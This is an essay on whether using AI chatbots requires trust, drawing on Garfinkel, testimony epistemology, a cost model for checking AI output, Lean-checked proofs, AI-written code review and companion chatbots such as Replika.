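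The angry replies show that people feel entitled to this sort of understanding, but conversation is still possible when very little is taken for granted, though it is slow and irritating. In one of the 25 cases the students reported, a woman pretended not to know what her husband meant when he asked if she had dropped off his shirts. He eventually broke the question into small pieces, asking whether she had seen the shirts, picked them up, put them in the car and left them at the laundry. She had to say yes each time, and he got his answer.

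A chatbot makes the slow way easier because the patient can ask it to explain "with caution" as many times as she likes. But each explanation adds more words, and she has to presume something about those too.

### Finding sense in random answers

Garfinkel also studied how much sense people can supply by themselves. He recruited ten undergraduates to try what he described as an alternative to psychotherapy. Each student explained a personal problem over an intercom to a counsellor in the next room, and then asked at least ten questions that the counsellor could answer with yes or no. After each answer, the student unplugged the line and recorded a comment. The counsellor was really an experimenter who gave equal numbers of yes and no answers, in an order he had set in advance with a table of random numbers.

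All the students got through the exchange without difficulty and thought they had received advice. A Jewish student asked whether he should keep dating a gentile girl, and the counsellor said no. Two questions later, the counsellor said he should keep dating her if his father agreed, even if his father seemed not to mean it. The student attributed this surprising answer to the counsellor not knowing his father. He said afterwards that the answers "had a lot of meaning to me". A physics student was told that he could get his degree and, several questions later, that he couldn't. He concluded that it would be foolish to keep trying for one.

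The students supplied the meaning of the counsellor's answers without noticing. When the physics student asked whether he should come to school every evening to study, the counsellor said only, "My answer is no." The student reported that the counsellor had told him not to study at school. When answers conflicted, students decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or changed his mind, or that they had phrased the question badly.

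The experiment gives some support to the idea that trust keeps a conversation going. A few students were unwilling to continue while they suspected a trick. Their suspicions usually faded if the next answer seemed sensible, especially if it agreed with what they already wanted to do. But many students who thought the answers might be coincidental saw the sense in them anyway, so suspicion didn't stop them from understanding the conversation.

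The result should also worry anyone who recommends trust on the grounds that it makes interactions meaningful. The students mostly trusted the counsellor, and the interactions made sense to them even though they contained no advice. If those interactions count as meaningful, trust can make almost any interaction meaningful.

A chatbot's answers are less empty, since they are not random and a sentence about two medicines has a meaning in English whoever reads it. But a user's impression that an answer fits her situation is weak evidence that it does, because she may have read much of the fit into it. This is more likely with vague advice such as "listen to your body", which suits nearly any illness, than with a specific instruction such as "take one tablet every eight hours".

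Garfinkel's students thought they were talking to a person, but the early history of chatbots suggests that people who know they are using a machine are no harder to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program called ELIZA at MIT in the mid-1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords from what the user typed and turning them into questions. If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on". Some people in Weizenbaum's office knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted time alone with it. Garfinkel later studied ELIZA and thought that it supplied only half of each exchange and the user supplied the rest.

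### Understanding a witness without believing him

A barrister cross-examining a witness can understand him even if she thinks he is lying. If he says he spent the evening at his sister's flat, the barrister has to understand that claim to know to ask the neighbours whether the lights were on. She presumes that he is answering her question and using words in their usual senses, but not that what he says is true.

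To understand a speaker, a listener has to know what the speaker would mean if he were cooperating, but doesn't have to believe that he is. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner, which implies that it is open. Suppose the passer-by knows the garage is shut and wants to send the driver on a wasted walk. The trick works because the driver asks himself what a cooperative person would mean. A more suspicious driver could work out the same meaning and stay with his car.

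Davidson's principle of charity requires more, since the barrister has to suppose that the witness is right about many ordinary matters, such as that people live in flats and that evening comes after afternoon. But she doesn't take his word for any of them, because she already believed them. An interpreter who applies the principle judges the speaker's beliefs against her own, which is almost the opposite of letting him tell her something new.

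The principle would cause trouble for someone who tried to treat everything a chatbot wrote as false. If the chatbot seemed wrong even about whether people swallow tablets, the patient would start to wonder what "tablet" meant in its answers. But she can check an answer without assuming it is false. She only has to suspend judgement until she has read the leaflet, and she can understand the answer just as well in the meantime.

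Someone who thinks understanding requires trust could reply that the barrister still trusts the witness's words to mean what they usually mean. In Nguyen's sense of trust she does, because she has stopped questioning their meaning. Nobody could read a page while questioning every word. Sometimes this trust is more substantial. If the chatbot warns of "serotonin syndrome" and the patient asks it what that is, her understanding of the warning depends on whether the explanation is right. She could look the term up, but then she would be relying on a dictionary.

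So understanding does seem to require leaving some things unquestioned, but this is much less than the kind of trust in AI that critics object to. The patient can take the chatbot's words in their ordinary senses without expecting goodwill from it, and she can wait to believe that the two medicines are safe together until she has checked.

### Taking someone's word

Understanding her chatbot would be of limited use to the patient if she never believed anything without checking it. Philosophers have long disagreed about what entitles people to believe testimony, that is, to believe something because someone has told them.

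David Hume held in 1748 that people believe witnesses because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. On his view, testimony is evidence in the way smoke is evidence of fire. Thomas Reid objected that children believe what adults tell them before they know how often adults are right, and would learn very little if they didn't. In 1764 he proposed that people have a natural tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe others, which experience later restrains.

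C. A. J. Coady made the case against Hume more precise in his book *Testimony* (1992). If "experience" means what humanity as a whole has observed, each of us knows nearly all of it from other people's reports, so Hume has assumed what he wanted to justify. If it means what one person has observed, it is far too little to justify relying on testimony as much as we do. The patient believes she knows her date of birth, but she has never checked it against anything except more testimony.

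Elizabeth Fricker accepts that nobody can check everything, but she denies that adults may therefore believe any speaker by default. In *Against Gullibility* (1994) she argued that a hearer should assess whether the particular speaker is sincere and knows about the subject. People usually do this without thinking, by noticing an odd tone or an inconsistent story. In practice Fricker often agrees with Reid's followers, who also stop believing a speaker when they have a reason to doubt him. They disagree about whether to believe a stranger when the hearer has no evidence either way.

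A chatbot is rather like that stranger to a new user, but the arguments for believing strangers don't apply to it. Reid appealed to a natural human tendency to tell the truth, whereas what a chatbot writes depends on its training, which may or may not favour the truth on a given subject. Coady argued that a public language could not exist if reports in it were generally false, because nobody could learn what its words meant, but English would survive even if every chatbot were wrong.

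Fricker's approach is also hard to apply to chatbots, because an invented drug interaction can read as smoothly as a real one. That leaves the kind of evidence Hume had in mind, which here is how often the chatbot has been right about similar questions. Hume's theory suits chatbots rather well, though it is hard to believe about children and their parents.

Believing a source because of its record may not involve trust. Faulkner, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sees a tension between acting on trust and acting on evidence. If someone believes that a friend will keep a promise only when she has evidence that he will, she doesn't trust him to keep it. By that standard, a patient who believes her chatbot because it has done well on thousands of drug questions has only predictive trust in it. She can believe what it writes without the kind of trust that Ryan and Hatherley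 think is misplaced in machines.

### Testimony or instrument reading

When a pharmacist tells a patient that two medicines are safe together, she vouches for that claim, and the patient can blame her if it's wrong. A thermometer reading of 38 degrees is evidence of a fever because of how thermometers work, even though nobody has told the patient anything.

A chatbot's answer resembles testimony because it is a sentence written in reply to a question, but it isn't clear that anyone has vouched for it. A sentence in an encyclopedia has an author who put it forward as true, while a chatbot can produce a sentence that no human has ever written or read. If testimony requires someone to vouch for what is said, the chatbot's answer is closer to a reading from an instrument.

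Boyd (2024) points out in *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?* that chatbots also differ from the machines people normally stop questioning. People stop questioning an alarm clock because it does only what its owner set it to do. People consult a chatbot because they don't know what it will write, and in this respect it resembles a person.

People don't know in advance what a thermometer will show, but they can predict how closely its reading will follow the temperature, and the manufacturer can state how far off it may be. A patient who asks a chatbot about two medicines usually has no such figure, because nobody has measured the chatbot's accuracy on most of the things people ask it. It may be right about one pair of medicines and wrong about the next.

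Boyd suggests that people might trust chatbots because they have no intentions. Someone who thinks that everybody is trying to mislead him may see a chatbot as the one neutral voice. This might partly explain why people in one study believed conspiracy theories less strongly after discussing them with a chatbot, although the researchers didn't commit to a single explanation. Boyd adds that a chatbot can be only as neutral as the material it draws on. Neutrality wouldn't be enough to justify trust anyway, since the table of random numbers that supplied the counsellor's answers had no intention of deceiving anyone either.

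### Staying alert without checking

*Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware") proposes a compromise between trusting an AI system blindly and questioning everything it produces. Under this compromise, people may take Nguyen's unquestioning attitude to the system if they are also ready to suspend that attitude when the system shows signs of being unreliable. This readiness, called epistemic vigilance, doesn't require actively looking for such signs. A driver listening to the radio can be vigilant about her engine if she would notice it starting to knock.

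This describes sensible people fairly well, but it depends on their recognising signs of unreliability. Garfinkel's physics student had a clear warning when the counsellor contradicted himself about the degree, but he went on to his next question. The skill that helped students find sense in the answers also made them bad at noticing that there wasn't any. The patient might do better if she asked her chatbot the same question in two separate conversations and compared the answers. But she would then be searching for signs of unreliability, which is checking rather than vigilance.

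### Trust among scientists

John Hardwig argued in two articles, from 1985 and 1991, that even scientists have to believe things they haven't checked. He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. No single member of a team that large has all the expertise the project needs, so each scientist has to accept results that she lacks the time or training to check. Hardwig concluded that the trustworthiness of other people is "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

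Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, calls this the necessary trust view and finds it convincing. This trust is directed at agents. Scientists count on their colleagues not to fake data or steal ideas, and would feel betrayed if they did. They also count on each other to make acceptable value judgements, for instance about how much evidence is enough when a mistake could hurt people.

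Scientists don't trust each other blindly. They keep records so others can check their work later, and journals send papers to reviewers. Garfinkel thought that checking up on someone lowers that person's standing, so people do it secretly or with some ceremony. He meant this to apply to scientists too. Peer review may work partly because it is such a ceremony. Reviewers examine everyone's papers, so no author has to feel accused. But reviewers can also be careless or dishonest, so someone still has to trust them.

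When scientists rely on an instrument that somebody understands, they are depending on other scientists. A biologist may not be able to explain how her microscope works, but she can trust the people who designed it, who do know and can answer for it.

Koskinen argues that many AI systems are neither colleagues nor ordinary instruments. She borrows Paul Humphreys's distinction between two ways a process can be opaque. A microscope is opaque to a biologist who hasn't studied optics, but she could learn how it works. A process is essentially opaque to people if, given the limits of human minds, they could never know everything relevant about how it reaches its results. Koskinen thinks many AI systems that scientists now use, including image classifiers, are essentially opaque, to their developers as much as to their users. Nobody understands such a classifier well enough to take full responsibility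 for its results, as someone could for an ordinary instrument, and the classifier can't take responsibility itself, as a colleague could.

She illustrates the problem with an experiment in which Tom Brown and his colleagues designed a small, brightly coloured patch that anyone could print. When the patch was in view, image classifiers labelled the picture a toaster, whatever else was in it. It isn't entirely clear why this worked. A scientist would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but could easily miss a less ridiculous mistake.

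Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend reliance on opaque computer simulations by pointing to their results. Scientists can test a simulation, compare it with known cases and look at its history of successes and failures, even if they can't follow each step. Koskinen agrees that scientists do this, but objects that Durán and Formanek leave out responsibility, which was the reason for thinking that science needs trust and not just reliance.

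Another proposal treats a scientist and her AI system as a single extended agent, with the human part taking responsibility for the whole, on the grounds that scientists trust one another even though people can't observe most of what goes on in their own brains. Koskinen answers that scientists accept a claim because of a justification that others can examine, not because of what went on in someone's brain, and an opaque system may provide a result with no such justification. The problem disappears if scientists use the system only to suggest ideas. If a program proposes a compound and a chemist then tests it in the laboratory, how the program arrived at it no longer matters.

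Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no adequate account of how trust works in science that depends on opaque AI. She does not conclude that scientists are wrong to use it. But she may ask too much of the people who take responsibility. Researchers still don't fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but doctors have good reason to prescribe it because other people have tested it and can answer for the tests. People who test a classifier could answer for it in the same way. Doctors would still be trusting the testers to have tested it properly, but not to understand everything inside it.

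A person can take that kind of responsibility only for what the tests cover. Someone who had tested a classifier on a million ordinary photographs could have honestly vouched for its performance on similar photographs, but would not have known how it would classify one that included Brown's patch.

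## Whether AI can be useful if everything is checked

A patient can understand a chatbot's answer without trusting it, and wait to believe it until she has checked it against the leaflet. If she does this every time, she will avoid many errors without having to trust the chatbot. But checking may take so long that she would have done better to look everything up herself. In that case, someone who refused to trust AI could still understand its answers but would have little reason to use it.

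### Trust as a way of saving effort

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued in *Trust and Power* that nobody could manage without trust. So many things might happen on any day that a person who trusted nothing would be too frightened to get out of bed. Trust lets her act as though most of them won't happen, or, as Luhmann put it, "prune the future so as to measure up to the present". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits him with the point that trust makes cooperation simpler, because people who trust their partners have no incentive to check up on them.

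Luhmann thought that even wary people depend on trust, because nobody can guard against one danger without taking other things for granted. For example, a woman who has a new lock fitted because she distrusts her neighbours trusts the locksmith.

Luhmann was using "trust" very broadly, to mean confidence in one's own expectations. He later narrowed the term in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann, 2000). Someone who leaves home each morning without a weapon usually hasn't considered carrying one, and he called this attitude confidence. He reserved "trust" for people who see an alternative and take the risk anyway, such as parents who could stay at home but hire a babysitter. He also thought that a risk calls for trust only if the possible harm is greater than the benefit, because otherwise people can simply calculate that it is worth taking. Without this kind of trust, people do less.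 For instance, they don't invest their money, or they put off medical treatment.

Cook, Hardin and Levi, in *Cooperation Without Trust?*, reply that much cooperation doesn't need trust. A shopkeeper in a small town may keep her word because everyone would hear about it if she didn't. Companies trade with strangers because courts enforce contracts, and an employer can give a worker heavy responsibilities without trusting him if she monitors what he does. Distrust can even help by leading people to set up institutions that make cheating harder. The introduction to *Whom Can We Trust?*, a later collection from the same research programme, gives the example of the medieval Maghribi traders, who did business over long distances under rules they had developed for dealing with one another. A trader who cheated was likely to lose income, status and friends.

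Much of this disagreement is about what "trust" means. Woodruff (2008), in *Book review*, notes that Cook and colleagues use Hardin's "encapsulated interest" account, which ties trust to the other person's own reasons for looking after one's interests. A customer who pays a stranger because the courts would punish fraud may not trust him much in this sense, but she has plenty of what Luhmann called confidence. Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, objects that some supposed cases of cooperation without trust are really coercion, and that voluntary cooperation requires trust. A closely watched worker who can't afford to leave may be coerced, but the term seems too harsh for two companies that freely signed a contract.

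Skyrms (2008), in *Trust, risk, and the social contract*, discusses David Hume's example of two neighbours who agree to drain a meadow they share. Each knows that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, so each has good reason to work as long as he expects the other to. Skyrms argues that we can explain how they start without assuming that people are born with some tendency to trust, once we consider how people come to interact with some partners and not others. Only neighbours who turn up to work get asked again, so people who do their share end up working mostly with each other.

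Most of these substitutes for trust are hard to apply directly to a chatbot. Reputation and contracts give the other party a reason to behave well, but a chatbot has no income or friends to lose. The company that makes it does have something to lose, and outside auditors may be able to do some of the checking for users. Users can also switch to another chatbot if the first gives bad answers. But while Hume's neighbours can see whether the meadow is still wet, the patient may never find out that an answer was wrong unless she checks. Monitoring is therefore the substitute she can most easily use herself, and the important question is how much time and effort it takes.

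### When a check is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows when checking is worthwhile. Suppose an AI system's output is right with probability p, and an error that the user doesn't notice costs her L minutes. A check takes her c minutes and catches a share d of the errors. If she doesn't check, her expected loss is (1 − p)L. If she does, she spends c minutes and still expects to lose (1 − p)(1 − d)L from the errors she misses. Checking is therefore worth it when

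(1 − p)dL > c.

The left-hand side is the loss that a check prevents on average.

Suppose the system is right 98 times out of 100 and a check catches 80% of its errors. A user asks it to write a party invitation, and a wrong date would take her an hour of phone calls to fix. Checking saves her an average of (1 − p)dL = 0.02 × 0.8 × 60 = 0.96 minutes, so she should check the invitation only if that takes less than about a minute. Now suppose the system is just as accurate at filling in her tax return, where a mistake would take her 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, to fix. Checking is then worthwhile if it takes less than 96 minutes, because a mistake takes a hundred times as long to fix.

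Checking becomes less worthwhile as systems improve. If the system were right 999 times out of 1,000, the longest check worth making would be about three seconds for the invitation and just under five minutes for the tax return. But people may give better systems work in which mistakes do more harm, and checking could then be as worthwhile as ever.

This rule compares checking with not checking. To find out whether AI is useful to someone who checks everything, we have to compare using it with doing the task unaided. If that would take her T minutes, she gains from using AI only if

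c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L < T.

For the tax return, she expects to lose 24 minutes to errors that her check misses. If the check takes an hour, the total is 84 minutes, so AI saves her time if filling in the return herself would take longer. For the invitation, the expected loss from missed errors is only about 14 seconds. If checking it takes five minutes and writing her own would have taken 15, she still saves almost ten minutes. She would save more by not checking, since her expected loss would then be only 1.2 minutes. So AI can be useful even to someone who checks more than she should.

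If people check every answer, AI is useless to them only when checking takes about as long as doing the task, or when the errors they miss cause serious harm. Checking a fact often takes as long as looking it up. If the patient's leaflet lists both of her medicines, she can answer her question by reading it and doesn't need the chatbot. Other answers are hard to find but easy to check. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone who is told 89 and 97 can confirm the answer in a minute with pencil and paper.

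The calculation leaves out the mistakes people make when they work unaided, and counting those would make AI look better. It also leaves out the work of redoing the task when a check finds an error, but at these error rates that adds less than 2% of T on average.

A more serious problem is that the user has to know p and d. She may overestimate d, since experiments with doctors suggest that people overlook errors they could have caught if they hadn't seen the machine's answer first. And if she never checks anything, she won't know much about p. An occasional check can therefore be worthwhile even when it isn't justified under the rule, because it also helps her judge how far to rely on later answers.

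### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that one of its unreleased models had written. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts covered 372 families of related results. Some of the problems had been open for decades.

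Mathematicians can check some of these proofs using Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can verify every step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Checking the logic of those proofs takes a reader very little time, and the computer should catch nearly every invalid step, so in the calculation c is small and d is close to 1.

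Somebody has to read the proofs that have no Lean version, and experts typically need months or years to review a major result. If each family contains one main result, more than 200 main results had no Lean version. OpenAI acknowledged that these might contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. An earlier release, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, was much easier to check because it covered only ten results and, as Willison (2026) notes, its repository included Lean versions.

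Even mathematicians who insist on reading every line could gain from the October release. One manuscript claims to settle a question about operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s. If experts took a year to confirm the proof, they would still have an answer that their field hadn't found in about eighty years. But few people can read such a proof, and they can't spend the same year on another one. So checking may be worthwhile for each manuscript even though there aren't enough experts to check them all soon.

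A computer can't do all of the checking even when a proof is written in Lean. It confirms that the proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement means what it should. Suppose someone tries to prove that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem, but accidentally defines "prime" to include every odd number. The statement then has an easy proof, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean would correctly accept it. The Lean leaderboard for AI-written proofs accordingly uses software to verify submitted solutions but puts new problems through careful review before adding them to the benchmark.

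Lean also can't show that a theorem is new or important, or that OpenAI has described its methods accurately. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who advises people to treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. Mathematicians who only want to use a theorem can ignore how its proof was found, because that doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

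### Code that people have to read

Programmers also use software to check their work, but these checks usually prove much less than Lean's do. Automatic tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. For most programs, nobody has written down exactly what the code should do in every case, so there is no complete description to check it against. Many companies therefore also ask a second engineer to read each proposed change, known as a pull request, before adding it to the program.

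*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to these reviews at a software company that was using AI to increase its output. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers twelve months to double the number of changes per person that made it into its programs. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI tools, and the increase grew as they gained experience. The company came close to doubling its output in April 2026, by which time it was labelling around 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

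The number of pull requests per reviewer also roughly doubled, and the pull requests got larger. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more of them than human review did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

This can happen even when reviewing everything is worthwhile. Suppose a change takes four hours to write by hand and 40 minutes to review, and an error that gets through takes up 6,000 minutes. If AI writes the change and p and d are the same as before, review and missed errors together take up 64 minutes on average, far less than four hours. The company therefore gains by using AI and having someone review every change. But the author saves the four hours, while somebody else spends the 40 minutes. If a reviewer's workload goes from ten changes a week to twenty, her reviewing time rises from under seven hours a week to over 13. She may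 start to hurry, and then she will probably catch fewer errors.

An automated reviewer might take one minute of someone's time but catch only 40% of errors. Review and missed errors would then take up 73 minutes per change, slightly more than with a human reviewer. If an error takes up only 600 minutes, though, the total is about 8 minutes with the automated reviewer and 42 with the human one. On these numbers, it makes sense to leave minor changes to software and save human reviewers for changes that could do serious damage. But software might do worse than this if it tends to miss the errors the AI system makes.

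He and colleagues found no sign that the company's code got worse. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, and so did fixes made after changes had gone in. This is reassuring, although engineers can reverse only the mistakes they notice, and a security flaw may go unnoticed for years. Because output roughly doubled, the number of reversed changes did too. Engineers also learn about each other's code by reviewing it, so less careful review could mean they learn less, which wouldn't show up as errors.

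The company is also unusual in that it paid for AI tools without limiting their use, and its developers chose when to start using them. He and colleagues suggest treating the effects as an upper bound rather than an industry average. But other companies could easily have the same problem with review, because AI can increase the amount of code without increasing the time people have to read it. Such a company may come to rely on code that nobody has read carefully, even if none of its engineers has decided to trust AI.

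### What the last check rests on

However many checks people make, the last one depends on something they haven't checked. A patient might check a chatbot's answer about her medicines against the leaflet, then check the leaflet by ringing a pharmacist, but the pharmacist looks the medicines up in a database that he hasn't checked. A mathematician who verifies a proof in Lean relies on Lean and on her computer. Reviews in History's *Why We Need a History of Trust* gives the everyday example of a passenger who gets into a lift and presumes that its cables are in good order.

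This regress supports Luhmann's view that people always have to take something for granted. But it doesn't follow that they have to accept an AI system's answers unchecked, because some things are safer to leave unchecked than others. Lean checks proofs with a small core program, which experts can examine once and then use for any number of proofs. Relying on that program is much safer than relying on hundreds of new, unread arguments.

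Institutions face a similar regress, since the people who make others cooperate have to cooperate themselves. An essay in Labaree's *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians* (2026) compares a well-designed institution to a lever, because the institution depends on people's contributions but a small contribution can secure a lot of cooperation. The problem of getting people to cooperate therefore recurs at each level, but it can become easier to solve.

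The calculation also gives people a reason to stop checking, because another check soon takes more time than it saves. After one check of the tax return, there is about a 0.4% chance that it contains an error the user has missed. A second check is worth at most 19 minutes of the user's time if it is as good as the first and doesn't tend to miss the same errors, and a third is worth less than four minutes. For the invitation, even the second check is worth less than 12 seconds.

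If she stops for that reason, she is relying on the tax return, but it is less clear that she trusts it. *Risk and Trust* (2012) traces the view that trust is a kind of risk assessment back to Thomas Hobbes. On that view, her calculation may well amount to trust. If trust is instead an alternative to calculating risks, she only relies on the return. She knows it could be wrong and would check it again if checking became easier.

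But she can't calculate everything, because deciding whether to check her values for p and d would require more estimates. Eventually she has to act on something she isn't questioning. If it hasn't occurred to her to do otherwise, Luhmann would call this confidence. It becomes unquestioning trust if she would also dismiss any doubt that came up.

A reader can choose what to question. If she hears that a batch of leaflets has a misprint, she can check hers, although she has to take something else for granted while she does. Similarly, she can question everything a chatbot tells her as long as she has something else to check it against.

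She can do all this without expecting goodwill from a chatbot, a leaflet or a computer program. But if her checking ends with a person, she may well have agent-directed trust in that person. If the pharmacist says he has looked up her two medicines when he hasn't, she can reasonably feel betrayed, even if he turns out to be right about them.

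## Whether a relationship with an AI needs trust

The patient with two medicines wants a correct answer, and she can get one by checking. Other people use chatbots for company. Marek, an imaginary widower, talks to one for half an hour every night about his day and his late wife. These conversations contain almost nothing for him to check. He wouldn't call them useful, but they are meaningful to him, and he would miss them badly.

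This kind of meaning more plausibly depends on trust than understanding or usefulness does. The argument is that people who are close leave things they value in each other's care and count on each other to look after them, which is a way of trusting each other. Trust is therefore part of what a close relationship is, not just something that helps it run smoothly. If the argument is right, Marek either trusts his chatbot or doesn't have a close relationship with it.

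### What people leave in each other's hands

Baier analysed trust as letting someone else look after something one values. She included conversation, along with chamber music and political life, among the things nobody can create or keep up alone. Someone who confides her troubles to a friend trusts the friend to know about her affairs, not to manage them. The friend should listen with some sympathy and keep the matter private. If the friend tried to remove the cause of the trouble without asking, that could be presumptuous.

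Friends rarely decide to entrust anything to each other. Baier later stressed in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997) that she hadn't meant to suggest that trusting is a deliberate choice, or that people who trust must have imagined how they could be betrayed. Marek could therefore have come to trust his chatbot without noticing.

The Danish philosopher and theologian Knud Ejler Løgstrup thought that even conversation between strangers involves trust. "In its basic sense trust is essential to every conversation," he wrote in *The Ethical Demand*, first published in 1956. He meant that speakers make themselves a little vulnerable in the hope of a response, not that listeners have to believe what they hear. The listener can accept what the speaker offers or leave her without a response. A man who tells a joke at dinner and meets silence, for example, may feel that he has been rejected along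 with the joke.

Løgstrup took an example from E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Leonard Bast, a poor clerk, visits two cultured sisters hoping to talk about books. They want to warn him that his employer may be about to go bankrupt. He turns on them and falsely accuses them of fishing for business secrets. Løgstrup thought Bast had exposed a hope that the sisters hadn't met, and that accusing them hurt him less than admitting this.

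According to Løgstrup, a speaker's exposure places a demand on the listener. The listener has some part of the speaker's life in his hands and ought to use that power for the speaker's good, even if the speaker doesn't ask him to. The injured man in the parable of the Good Samaritan may say nothing and expect nothing, and the Samaritan still ought to help. Someone who talks to a chatbot also exposes himself, but it isn't clear that the chatbot can have an obligation to him.

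Kirton, in *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security*, explains why it hurts so much when such hopes fail. He thinks people need secure attachments to individuals and groups. When they trust someone, their underlying concern is whether they matter to that person for their own sake. He contrasts two students who are too busy with a deadline to buy dinner. John plans to take his flatmate's food from the fridge without asking, and will go hungry if there isn't any. Maria's flatmate has promised to shop for her. If the flatmate doesn't bother, Maria will go hungry too, but she will also have learned something about how much she matters to her flatmate.

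This supports a link between trust and relationships, but a weaker one than the argument needs. A mother may love a son who steals from her to buy drugs, and not trust him with anything, yet the relationship still matters to her very much. Kirton's view that distrust can also be betrayed suggests why. A woman who suspects her partner of cheating is still hurt to find that she was right. Trust and distrust both involve a concern about mattering to the other person, so a close relationship may need that concern rather than trust. Cunningham (2024), in *Matters of Trust*, describes trust as a necessary component of intimacy. This is more plausible if intimacy means something narrower than a relationship that matters, since the mother has lost intimacy with her son but still has a relationship with him.

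### Confiding in something that cannot judge

People sometimes confide more easily when trust isn't at issue. In *Self-Disclosure to AI*, Jiang (2024) discusses BlabDroid, a project by the artist Alexander Reben in which small, plain robots asked people personal questions. People told the robots secrets, often more readily than they would have told a human. Jiang calls this a paradox because the robots had no empathy and understood nothing.

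This is less of a paradox if confiding in a person is difficult mainly because that person may think less of you. A robot can't think less of you, so confiding in it takes less courage and less trust. There is still some risk. As Jiang points out, a company may store what users tell its machines and use it for its own purposes, and users who feel unjudged may not think about this. But that worry is about the company rather than what the robot thinks of them.

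On Kirton's account, people who trust are looking for the reassurance that someone who could have rejected them didn't. If Marek admits to a friend that he was sometimes cruel to his wife, and the friend stays, he gets that reassurance. A chatbot that answers every confession kindly can't give it to him, however well it phrases the answer, because he never risked being rejected.

### Whether the relationship is counterfeit

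Critics of companion chatbots can accept that users trust them, but object that a chatbot can't honour that trust. As *The Development of Overtrust* points out, an artefact doesn't feel that it mustn't disappoint anyone. Ryan warns that what Coeckelbergh calls quasi trust can deceive people about what AI systems are capable of. On this view, Marek's friendship is counterfeit. His conversations comfort him, but that doesn't make them genuine, just as a forged banknote isn't real because shops accept it.

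In *Can we trust robots?* (2012), Coeckelbergh bases his defence on a view of trust that puts less weight on choice and control than the view that individuals choose whether to trust. On this view, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises it, people are born into a social life that already contains a basic confidence, and only sometimes step back to assess whether someone deserves it. Trusting in this way presupposes that the other party can use language, is free, and has a social relation to the person who trusts. Coeckelbergh asks only whether robots appear to meet these conditions. He holds that, whatever a robot's scientific or metaphysical status, interaction based on this appearance is a "(quasi-)social relation", a phrase quoted in *The Psychological Implications of Companion Robots*.

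A current chatbot appears to use language much more fully than any robot did in 2012. But it appears less free, because users know that a company can change its behaviour overnight. Appearance alone also seems too little to base trust on, since a swindler also appears to meet the conditions for trust.

In *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations*, Safdari (2024) thinks that trust in a machine begins with empathy, not with judging how reliable the machine is, as most researchers assume. People experience some machines as having minds, or something like minds. Safdari calls these machines "otheroids" because they are neither ordinary tools nor fully other people. He thinks this experience contains the beginnings of trust, which can develop into a basic form of trust as the person and the machine build up a history together.

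This fits Marek better than the usual assumption does. He has never worked out how often his chatbot is right, and he couldn't say what it would be right about. But he has spent his evenings with it for two years. That history can explain why he trusts the chatbot without showing that it deserves his trust. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* calls this trust without trustworthiness.

Safdari tries to answer the objection that people feel only disappointed by machines, not betrayed. What happened with Replika, a companion app, counts against that objection. In February 2023 the company behind the app stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic conversation. Many users wrote that a partner had turned cold on them, and some grieved as if for a death. Some of their anger was at the company, but they grieved for the companion and were hurt by its coldness.

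Ryan can say that these feelings were misplaced, using Kirton's distinction between feeling betrayed and being betrayed. Kirton mentions couples who agree that neither owes the other fidelity, but who still feel betrayed when their partner sees somebody else. The feeling is evidence that the person who feels betrayed trusted the other, but not that the other had accepted that trust.

So the two sides disagree less about users than they seem to. Their remaining disagreement is about whether a relationship has to be mutual. Baier noted that even a helpless infant has some power over its parents, who are vulnerable to it. Her other example of extreme dependence, trust in God, is closer to the case of chatbots, since a believer can offend God, on some accounts, but can't injure him. Believers call this a relationship, but they also think that God cares about them, and few would go on praying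 in the same spirit if they became convinced that nobody was listening.

### What the trials measured

Therapy is a good place to look for evidence because therapists have long held that treatment works partly through their working relationship with the patient, which they call the therapeutic alliance. *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* follows Edward Bordin in dividing this alliance into agreement on goals, the assignment of tasks, and a bond. It denies that a chatbot can form a genuine therapeutic relationship and suggests aiming for a "digital therapeutic alliance", which exists only in the user's perception. *Mentalizing Without a Mind* adds that patients learn from therapy when they feel deeply understood, a feeling that gives rise to what researchers call epistemic trust. It also reports that lonelier people, who might benefit most, are less inclined to trust AI.

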